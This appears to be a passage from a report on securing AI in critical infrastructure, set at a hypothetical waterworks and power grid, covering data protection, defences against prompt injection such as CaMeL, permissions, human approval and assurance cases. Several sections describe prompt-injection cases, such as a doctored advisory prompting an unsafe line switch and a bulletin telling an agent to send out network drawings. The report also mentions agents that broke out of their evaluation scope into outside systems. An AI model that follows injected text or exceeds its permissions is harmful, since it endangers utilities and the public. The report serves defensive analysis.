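Two servers working together learn nothing about a town's stock from its shares, but all three could work it out by adding the shares up. The towns therefore have to trust that at least one server is honest, which is easier if rival firms run them. Additions like those in this example take little computation, but multiplications require the servers to exchange messages, and a neural network needs at least one multiplication for almost every parameter. Chrapek and colleagues think this method has much the same practical limits as homomorphic encryption. Both seem best for small, occasional calculations between organisations that have good reasons not to share data.

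### OpenMined's proposals

OpenMined calls such methods privacy-enhancing technologies and wants infrastructure operators to adopt them before a major incident forces them to. One proposal is originator controls, which are rules that stay with the data and govern each request to use it. Whether a request is allowed depends on who is asking, how sensitive the data is and the circumstances of the request. At the waterworks, the pump vendor's software could read vibration data but not the logic diagrams during a service visit, and could read nothing afterward.

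Attribution-based control is a more ambitious proposal. The owner of data decides which AI outputs the data will support and how strongly, and the user of the AI decides which sources to rely on and how strongly. For dosing, a system could keep a separate model for each plant and combine the models' answers using weights. A river-fed plant could give the models from lake-fed plants a weight of zero, and if a plant withdrew its data, its model would be removed too.

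Attribution-based control needs an AI system that keeps its data sources separate. OpenMined says that current models cannot identify precisely how training data affects their outputs, so an operator can't add this control to an ordinary language model by changing its access rules. OpenMined also expects privacy-enhancing technologies to reduce false outputs and system failures, but offers no measurements. This seems doubtful for most of these technologies, because they govern who can read the data. A water treatment model that was never trained on flood data will underdose chemicals just as badly inside a protected environment.

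OpenMined's most useful idea for assurance is to let authorised outsiders stress-test a model without giving everyone access to everything. It doesn't describe a procedure, but confidential computing makes one possible. The supplier, the operator and an independent evaluator first inspect the test program and agree on what it may output, such as the number of doses that were too low and by how much. The supplier then puts its model into an attested environment, the operator adds its records, and the evaluator adds a secret set of test cases, perhaps 300 storms. The evaluator never sees the model or the records, and the supplier can't train its next version to pass the test cases because it never sees them.

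Baseline access controls would normally require one party to show its material to another. The sealed test avoids that, but an evaluator who learns only that 12 of 300 doses were too low can't tell why. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to release failed cases. They would also have to limit the number of tests, because many slightly different ones could gradually reveal the records. Contracts and law determine whether a supplier has to accept such a test.

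### The security of the hosting site

Since confidential computing again depends on physical security, an operator needs a way to judge a hosting site. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, provides a scale for this. Each level describes the attacker that a site should probably be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

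| RAND level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable state agency on a top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

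These levels are unrelated to the four in IEC 62443, although both scales use the abbreviation SL. RAND's scale is about model theft, while a water utility is more concerned about its own records. The scale is still useful because someone who can copy a model from a server can often copy the utility's data from it too. An amateur could afford the parts for TEE.fail, but getting physical access to the server usually takes an insider, so a customer that relies on attestation should probably look for at least level 3.

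No official standard yet covers an entire AI data centre. Guo and Tomlinson describe their draft, SP 800-239, as a first step towards the established security standards that these sites lack. Existing security catalogues are a reasonable starting point but fit imperfectly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, they focus on traffic into and out of a data centre, whereas AI training produces enormous traffic between the machines inside it.

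Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their models, and the data centre has to protect itself from both. They recommend continuous verification of every user and device, confidential computing, and a person's approval before a new model goes into service. They also cover failures that don't involve an attacker, such as chips that passed factory tests but occasionally make calculation errors. Encryption would not prevent these errors, which would be a safety problem for a hosted dosing model.

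The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, staff and supply chain to separate work. Security in those areas is what stops someone from attaching a device to a server's memory, so a data centre could follow the whole draft, including its advice on confidential computing, and still be vulnerable to TEE.fail. Comments closed on 25 September 2026. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that the document is voluntary for private companies but may apply to them through procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications did.

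### Running a smaller model on site

The simplest way to keep data from an outside firm is not to send it. CISA and its partners advise operators to minimise the sensitive data they share with externally hosted models. This is easy for the dosing model, which is small enough to run on an ordinary industrial computer and has to run inside the plant anyway. None of the four techniques would protect its live readings better than keeping them there.

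The choice is harder for the office language model. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators can run open models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Chrapek and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters on a single server processor with a list price of $2,130, and it produced text faster than people read. A model of that size will make more mistakes than the best hosted ones, but it may be good enough for searching old manuals and summarising shift reports.

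An operator that runs the AI on site has to install updates, restrict access and keep backups itself. A neglected server in a pump house may be easier to steal data from than a good data centre. A local model can also leak data if every employee can ask it about every document, because one stolen password then exposes all of them. Outside hosting is probably safer for a utility that can't maintain a server, provided the utility doesn't upload its drawings or logic diagrams.

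A larger utility would benefit from sorting its data before choosing a technique. Drawings, logic diagrams and live control data can stay on site, where a smaller model can process them. Where several plants need their records for a shared model, they could use federated learning with secure aggregation. A hosted model in an attested environment can handle reports that would be embarrassing but not dangerous if leaked. A water authority with one employee could share a local server with its neighbours, if one of them has the staff to maintain it.

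## Limiting what language models and agents may do

If the waterworks runs its office language model on its own server, the waterworks' data stays on site, but the model still reads text that outsiders wrote, such as supplier bulletins, emails and downloaded manuals. That text can influence the model's answers, and an agent can act on a bad answer.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid assistant with the same weakness. It recommends an unsafe switching action after an adversary corrupts one of its sources. Suppose a city's only supply is two parallel lines that can each carry 500 megawatts (MW), and a doctored vendor advisory leads the assistant to recommend switching one off for an urgent inspection. At 3 a.m. each line carries 200 MW, so either could carry all 400 MW. At 6 p.m. each carries 300 MW, so the remaining line would have to carry 600 MW, more than its limit. The recommendation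 looks like normal procedure at both times, but in the evening it could black out the city.

The advisory might contain an instruction addressed to the model, or it might only falsely claim that this type of equipment is about to fail. Engineers have much better defences against such instructions than against false claims.

### Why there is no patch for prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction, with SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the waterworks' billing site has a box for the customer's name, and the site's software pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. Someone who types SQL instead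 of a name can make the database run it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever it contains.

A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the developer's instructions, the operator's request and a vendor's advisory as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the advisory as untrusted or train the model to prioritise the operator's request. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they do not create a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

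He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting on their behalf. An operator can fix an ordinary software flaw by installing a patch, but should assume that a language model will sometimes be tricked, and limit what it could do as a result. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

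### Filters against attackers who adapt

Many defences leave the model in control and try to keep harmful text away from it, or to detect when such text has influenced it. *RATION* (2026) describes one such defence, MELON, which checks whether the agent would take a similar action without the user's request. If it would, something the agent read probably prompted the action.

Such defences often do well against a fixed list of attacks but badly against attackers who study the defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one, using automated search and human effort. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero.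 According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had earlier bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50 percent.

Attacks on a waterworks might succeed less than 90 percent of the time, because the researchers spent considerable resources on theirs and an attacker who emails a supplier bulletin usually can't see how the model responds. The results are still a good reason to ignore a vendor's near-zero attack success rate unless the testers were free to change their attacks.

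Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 test scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach. If they counted only the attacker's first attempt, the success rate was between 0 and 1 percent. Real attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is

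1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. To keep the probability of any success below 1 percent over 100 attempts, each attempt's chance of success would have to be less than 1 in 10,000. By the 3/λ rule, showing this takes about 30,000 test attacks, all of which must fail, and a real attacker may use an attack that the testers never thought of.

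Attempts are rarely independent. A model that ignores an attacker's email once will probably ignore an identical copy, so repeating it may gain the attacker little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

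Engineers can instead build the system so that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions, even if the text fools a model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a short program that lists the steps. It never sees the documents that the agent will read.
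2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, such as a mail reader or a file store.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads it and returns a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against the operator's policies and allows or refuses the call.

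Suppose a clerk at the waterworks asks the system to list this month's bulletins about the chlorine analyser and save the list in the maintenance folder. The plan is to fetch the bulletins, extract the relevant ones and save the list. If a bulletin contains an instruction to email the plant's network drawings to a stranger, the quarantined model might copy that instruction into the list, but no email goes out because the plan has no step that sends one.

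Untrusted text can still affect a choice within the plan. If the plan is to open a work order for any urgent bulletin, a bulletin falsely described as urgent will lead to one. The operator therefore has to treat every branch of the plan as something an outsider might trigger.

The labels also give some protection against false data. The waterworks could adopt a policy that any correction to the outlet analyser must come from a laboratory record. A correction of 0.9 mg/L from a supplier's bulletin would keep its label through later summaries and calculations, so the interpreter would block it. But in the original case, a technician read the model's advice and changed the analyser by hand, so there would have been no tool call for CaMeL to block.

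The grid assistant has the same gap. If the false advisory contains no instruction, the assistant can follow its plan exactly and still recommend switching off the line. The interpreter can label the recommendation as based on a vendor's advisory, which gives the operator a reason to check it, but it can't detect that the advisory is false.

### Results, and what they cost in usefulness

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that its protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Suppose a coordinating agent at the waterworks receives a summary of a bulletin and includes it in a request to the agent that writes work orders. The second agent treats the whole request as trusted, including any instruction from the bulletin that remains in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions,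 that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the data. They tested both versions with 949 attack cases per model across office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

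| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that CaMeL is unnecessary, because stronger, adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model in a large-scale test. Zero successes in 949 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, at which 100 independent attempts would have a 33 percent chance of at least one success. The zeros for multi-CaMeL are better evidence because its design gives a reason to expect them, whereas the only evidence for an unprotected model is its test record.

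The extra security makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the strongest two. Some of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write a program that handles a maintenance log without having seen one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters. The delay matters little for a monthly report but might matter to an operator handling an incident.

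CaMeL's principle is also harder to apply to agents that type free-form commands into a computer. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it to such agents and found no clear drop in successful attacks. The paper's version of another control, Progent, did no better on security and cut usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models where this was measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. Commands are likely harder to control because a single permitted command can do many different things, whereas a tool that only saves a file in one folder is easy to check. Infrastructure operators should probably give their agents a few narrow tools and no command line.

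CaMeLoT, a successor from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. The operator can then require a certain order of events. For the grid assistant, a useful rule would be

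always (switching a line off ⇒ a load calculation has passed)

If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model can try to repair the plan by adding the missing calculation. The method handles loops conservatively and may reject some safe plans. It also can't verify that the load calculation is correct, so power engineers still have to check it.

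### Separate identities and narrow permissions

An agent that uses a technician's login has all the technician's permissions, and the logs record its actions under the technician's name. CISA and its partners advise operators to log an AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators could then tell whether a person or an agent had made a bad correction to an analyser. Staff could also suspend the agent's account without locking anyone in the control room out of their own.

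The separate account should have only the permissions its task requires, which is known as least privilege. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier may not change the waterworks' analyser, so an agent reading the supplier's bulletin may not change it either. The rule makes agents much less useful for handling outside mail, but a utility with one employee could apply it without understanding how the model works, whereas CaMeL requires someone to write policies and maintain an interpreter.

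Permissions can also vary with the request. In a defence called Tool Filter, the system chooses the agent's tools based on the trusted request, before the agent reads anything else. An agent asked to summarise emailed bulletins would get a tool for reading mail but not one for sending it.

CISA and its partners give the example of a model that has read-only access to OT data and predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Read-only access prevents the model from changing settings, and a data diode can enforce this physically. But an agent with read-only access can still leak what it has read, so an agent with access to sensitive drawings should not also be able to send messages outside the company.

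For actions that change something, the most important consideration is whether staff can undo the consequences. Undoing the action itself may not be enough.

| Action | What staff can undo | Suitable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search old manuals | Nothing has changed | Agent acts alone |
| Draft a work order | Delete the draft | Agent acts alone, up to a daily limit |
| Correct the outlet analyser | Restore the setting, but not recall water already in the town's pipes | A person approves after a hand test |
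| Switch off a transmission line | Reconnect the line, but not undo a blackout | A person approves after a load calculation |
| Delete historian records | Nothing, unless a backup exists | No agent has this permission |

Software outside the model has to enforce these permissions, since an instruction to stay within scope is only text in the model's input and can't block an action. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gone beyond their assigned scope during security evaluations and broken into outside organisations' systems. At the waterworks, the safety controller and the trip would still limit the dose if an agent got past its permissions.

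### When human approval becomes a formality

Two actions in the table depend on a person recognising a bad proposal, which people do not do reliably. In a simulated-flight experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that when an automated aid failed to report problems, students using it missed more of them than students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though other, reliable instruments contradicted it. Experienced control-room staff may do better, but an experiment on students can't show by how much.

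CISA and its partners recommend human oversight despite the risk of over-reliance on AI, but they give no figures for how often operators accept bad advice. Thapa and colleagues note that an AI system may act too fast for any approval process to keep up. An operator who buys an approval system therefore has little evidence of how well it will work and should measure its performance locally.

A person checking an assistant's advice needs information from a separate source. A grid operator who reads the doctored advisory and the assistant's summary of it still has only one source. Asking the assistant to explain itself adds little, because the explanation draws on the same advisory. A load calculation from live measurements is independent, and at 6 p.m. it would show 600 MW on a line built for 500 MW. The operator could also call the vendor on the number in the contract. At the waterworks,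 staff could test the water by hand, which would show 0.1 mg/L of chlorine when the analyser reads 1.0 mg/L after the false correction.

A request may expire before these checks are finished. If the load calculation takes two minutes and the phone call ten, a five-minute deadline leaves time only for the calculation. The system should treat a request that expires unanswered as refused, so that an attacker gains nothing by inventing a deadline. Conventional protection equipment should handle real emergencies that need a response within seconds, because it works without input from a model or a person.

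The number of approval requests matters as much as the time spent on each. Suppose a utility's agents propose 200 consequential actions a day. One person who spends a minute on each needs three hours and 20 minutes. If fixed policies could safely allow 180 of the actions, that person could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 20 in the same total time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that needing fewer approvals is a neglected benefit of defences that enforce policies outside the model. They measure autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without approval while staying secure. In their tests, an agent that planned with the policies in mind achieved more autonomy without completing fewer tasks. Needing fewer approvals offsets part of the lost usefulness in CaMeL's benchmark scores,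 which don't count the time that people save.

A log with no refusals may mean that all the proposals were good or that nobody was checking them. The utility can test whether staff are checking by planting bad proposals among the real ones and blocking them from reaching the equipment. If staff refuse all 30 planted proposals, the 3/λ rule supports a claim that they miss fewer than one in ten. If they accept half, the utility should treat approval as a formality when it estimates risk. The planted proposals need to look as plausible as the doctored advisory did, and some should arrive at night.

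Approval also fails when refusing is harder than accepting. If staff can accept a proposal with one click but must write a reason and call a manager to refuse it, they will accept more when they are tired. Requiring the operator to enter the result of the independent check before either button works would remove much of the difference in effort.

### Unapproved use by staff

All these controls apply to AI systems that the operator knows about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water companies about unapproved use of AI tools. Only one company reported seeing none, which it attributed to blocking such tools early and comprehensively. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used them. Users included office staff, operational staff and administrators with elevated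 permissions, and unapproved use continued after companies introduced approved alternatives.

The percentages are rough because they are impressions from managers, who may not know what happens on a night shift. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incidents and no sign that staff were using unapproved agents or relying on unapproved tools for safety-critical tasks. Unapproved use usually meant a person asking a public chatbot for help. That is less alarming than an unapproved agent with a login, but it can still reproduce the waterworks' calibration failure. A technician who pastes the doctored bulletin into a chatbot at home may get the same bad advice, and the company will have no log of it.

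Blocking public tools on company computers reduces the problem, and CISA and its partners suggest inspecting prompts for sensitive data before they leave the network, but neither measure covers personal phones. An approved tool that staff like using would probably help more, even if some continue to use others. The waterworks can also rely on change control for the analyser itself. A hand test and a second person's review would catch the bad correction whether the advice came from an approved agent, a chatbot on a phone or the bulletin.

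## Assurance cases and independent assessment

The waterworks can now show an inspector its test records, a proof about its safety controller, signed model files and a list of what each agent may do. Someone still has to judge whether this evidence justifies letting the model set the dose. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. British nuclear and railway companies have for decades written safety cases, which are assurance cases that cover only safety.

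### From a top claim to the evidence

An assurance case begins with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, offers a general version, that within its defined scope the system achieves its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". An operator has to make this claim specific by stating, for example, which river the plant uses, what authority the model has and which risks are unacceptable.

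The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 3,000 successful trials of the trip are evidence, but the author also has to explain why feeding its sensor over-chlorinated water fairly imitates a real overdose.

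The last step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety case includes the claim that every identified hazard has been mitigated. A security threat defeats this safety claim, because an attacker who gets around the signature check on updates could install software that changes the car's perception thresholds.

Suppliers and operators need different top-level claims in their assurance cases. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the manufacturer's claim covers the system's intended use and the operator's covers its actual use. An operator such as a waterworks can therefore reuse the supplier's evidence only where the two uses match.

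### A short case for the waterworks

The waterworks' top claim could be that, while the river's chlorine demand is between 0.5 and 2.5 mg/L, the plant can dose automatically without the residual falling below 0.2 mg/L and will cause a dangerous overdose no more than once in 10,000 years.

| Kind | Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model proposes a dangerous overdose at most once a decade | Logged proposals from similar plants, laboratory reference tests | The record belongs to an older version |
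| Safety | The trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 successful trials | Its sensor has aged since the trials |
| Safety | No single fault both causes an overdose and disables the trip | Wiring inspection, attempts to defeat both layers at once | Both sensors share a reference solution |
| Safety | The safety controller keeps the residual above 0.2 mg/L | The calculation on paper, a mixing test in the tank | Some water crosses the tank unmixed |
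| Security | The installed model and settings are the ones that engineers tested | Signature checks, change records | Someone can bypass the signature check |
| Security | No single intrusion can falsify the model's reading and the trip's | Network inspection, penetration test | One laptop calibrates both instruments |

The safety claims depend on the security claims, because test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Security also depends on safety engineering. Staff need a quick way to restore the previous model when an update causes problems, but an emergency password for doing so gives intruders another way in. Zhao notes that maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic links can add to a system's attack surface.

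Zhao favours keeping the two arguments separate and having the specialists exchange information at agreed points. At the waterworks, the safety engineers would tell the security team which false readings could cause an overdose, and the security team would tell the engineers which readings an intruder could falsify.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of shared causes, that a technician connects the trip to the model's outlet analyser. The claims about single faults and single intrusions are then both false. The 3,000 trials are still genuine, and a new trial would probably succeed too, because the technician feeds the sensor water that does contain too much chlorine. But the trials never tested the case that now matters, in which the sensor reads falsely low.

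The overdose part of the top claim depended on multiplying the rate of dangerous proposals, one a decade, by the trip's failure probability, one in 1,000. If false low readings cause half of the dangerous proposals, the trip now misses that half, and the plant can expect a dangerous overdose about once in 20 years. The underdose claim still holds because the safety controller's monitor has its own analyser. With a written case, the technician can check which claims rely on the trip's wiring before working on it.

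### AMLAS, stage by stage

The claim about the model needs its own argument. The best-known method for building one is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the method into six stages. The team ends each stage by filling in a template for part of the safety argument, and may have to return to an earlier stage if the result is bad.

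In the first stage, scoping, the team decides what the plant needs from the component, regardless of the component's technology. The team takes account of other equipment and people, so a conventional backup can reduce what has to be proved about the model. The team also has to consider whether the people meant to catch the model's errors will trust it too much.

In the second stage, the team turns this need into measurable requirements for the model. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing. The requirements include locating pedestrians to within five pixels in each image and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The dosing model aims for a residual of 1.0 mg/L, so if it underestimates the demand by more than 0.8 mg/L, the residual falls below 0.2. It can overestimate by up to 3.0 mg/L before the residual exceeds 4. A requirement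 for average accuracy would not reflect this difference. On the morning of the storm, the model underestimated the demand by 0.9 mg/L.

In the third stage, the team states what data it needs and checks whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is hard to achieve even for simple tasks. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Imbalance can be easier to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6 percent male. The waterworks has two million readings, but most come from ordinary days.

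In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, test them on data kept out of training and record why they chose one. In the fifth stage, verification, a team with a different attitude from the developers collects its own data and tries to make the model fail. The developers must not see this data, because they could tune the model to pass those particular cases without fixing the general weakness. In the sixth stage, the team installs the model and tests it with the real equipment. Some requirements, such as answering in time, are meaningful only in that setting.

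*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. A water authority with one employee could not produce them, so the supplier would have to. AMLAS is also mainly for models that learn from labelled data before deployment, so it fits the dosing model well but not the office language model. Because the method takes the plant's safety requirements as given, even a perfect AMLAS file could support the wrong chlorine limit.

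### Trusting the system around the model

Traditionally, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, including how it fails. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think this is infeasible for machine learning. They would have an assurance case treat the model as untrusted and draw most of its confidence from simpler equipment that guards it.

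Bloomfield and Rushby point to nuclear plants, which have separate layers for ordinary control, for limiting a disturbance and for shutdown. The dosing model, the safety controller and the trip are layered in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that nobody can assure a guard that relies on the AI it guards for its information about the world. A trip that shares the dosing model's analyser has a simpler form of the same fault.

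Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They acknowledge that some guards need AI themselves. A chlorine analyser can check a dose without AI, but a guard that looks for people on a railway track probably needs a learned model. Its designers can make it different from the main system, but *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) warns that diversity can add complexity and give attackers more targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends a guard without machine learning where one is possible, because the guard needs more assurance than the component it monitors and a learned guard may be impossible to verify.

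In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecoms engineer says that separate AI systems should generate the guardrails and the software they guard, just as developers shouldn't test their own code. Another respondent advises, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". Boxing it in is sensible, but an assurance case should disclose the AI, because an assessor who doesn't know that a component uses machine learning has no reason to ask about drift or training data.

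The argument for guards is convincing for overdoses at the waterworks, but the trip meets the 10,000-year target only if the model rarely proposes an overdose. The plant still needs some evidence about the model, and AMLAS is a reasonable way to organise it. For a language model that drafts advice, there may be no simple guard, because no instrument measures whether advice is good.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

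Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a prominent critic of safety cases, argued in 2011 that they are prone to confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe, she argued, will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. Such bias contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, in part because those responsible assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

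One reply is to make the argument stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step to be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its supporting claims are true. "The model chose a good dose in all 300 laboratory tests, so it is safe in floods" fails this standard. To repair the step, the case's author has to add claims that the 300 tests cover every kind of floodwater in the stated scope, that the laboratory reproduces the tank's conditions correctly and that the installed model is the tested one. Each new claim needs evidence. If the author can't find evidence that the tests cover every kind of floodwater in scope, the top claim has to exclude floods.

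Another reply is to require the author to record defeaters, including unresolved ones. This makes doubts harder to hide, but an author who wants approval can still list only objections that are easy to answer. It's safer to have people who gain nothing from approval identify and record the defeaters.

An operator can also measure how well reviewers find errors in an assurance case. Suppose someone plants ten errors in a copy of the case, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real errors. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the case had about 15 real errors and about six remain. Leveson's criticism applies to any report that a company writes about its own product, including a test report. An assurance case at least makes its argument explicit, so a hostile reader can challenge specific points.

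### What operators need from the evidence

Even an assurance case written honestly may rest on research done under conditions that no plant can reproduce. Thapa and colleagues find that studies of AI security tend to assume repeatable experiments, models and data that the researchers can inspect, clear system boundaries, and attackers with known limits. Operators have proprietary vendor products, incomplete measurements, a mixture of old and new equipment, and little tolerance for false alarms. A defence that needs the model's weights or frequent retraining may work well in a study but be useless to a town that bought a model it cannot inspect or retrain.

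Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a protective measure would work in infrastructure.

| Criterion | Usual focus of research | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Accuracy or speed of the detector | A short time from the start of unsafe behaviour until the plant has contained it |
| Explainability and interpretability | General explanations of a model's output | Grounds to trust, override or abandon the output while there is time to act |
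| Adversarial robustness | One kind of attack on a benchmark | Acceptable safety when several attacks and operating stresses combine |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Signatures and lists of components | These, plus control of updates, quick rollback and tests of behaviour |
| Incident response | Technical failures, with procedures from office security | Ways to quarantine a model, keep evidence, work with the vendor and run without AI |

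The first criterion makes a difference at the waterworks. In the storm, the safety controller took over at once and the residual fell no lower than about 0.25 mg/L. If the monitor had instead alerted an operator who took 15 minutes to switch over, the residual would have fallen to 0.18 mg/L, even with a detector that was just as fast and accurate.

The criteria are useful headings for an assurance case, but they don't set a standard for passing. They come from coding 226 publications by theme, which requires judgement, and the coverage is uneven. Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 of the sources to new capabilities for attackers and defenders, 35 to organisations' capacity to respond and only 23 to failures that spread between systems. They warn that these counts measure what people have written about, not how often such events occur.

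### Who checks the case

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment of functional safety, and the assessor has to be more independent as the SIL rises.

| Target | Least independence the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person with no responsibility for the work |
| SIL 2 | Such a person, or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
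| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is appropriate if the design is unusually complex, the technology is new or the team has little experience with it. Most learned components would meet at least one of these conditions. The one-employee water authority needs an outside assessor even for SIL 1, since it has no other employee who could do the assessment.

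Aviation regulators are developing methods specifically for learned components. Conventional aircraft software has to be traceable from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a model's millions of learned numbers can't be traced this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore uses learning assurance, which examines the data, the training process and the evidence that the model copes with new inputs. The agency has started with the uses that are easiest to justify. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first usable guidance covered Level 1, where AI assists a person. A 2024 edition added Level 2, where people and AI work as a team. The dosing model acts all day without anyone's approval, so it would probably belong in Level 3, advanced automation.

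In nuclear power, the operator typically makes the safety argument and the regulator's specialists challenge it. A 2024 joint paper on AI by the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advises developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to keep applying established nuclear safety principles. The paper gives developers an idea of what the regulators are likely to ask, but it doesn't set a pass/fail test for AI systems.

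To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, an auditor checks whether it has procedures for managing AI risk, reviewing performance and making improvements. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, stress that conformity does not validate the safety or security of any system the organisation runs. A waterworks with well-documented procedures could earn the certificate even if its automatic shutdown relied on the wrong sensor.

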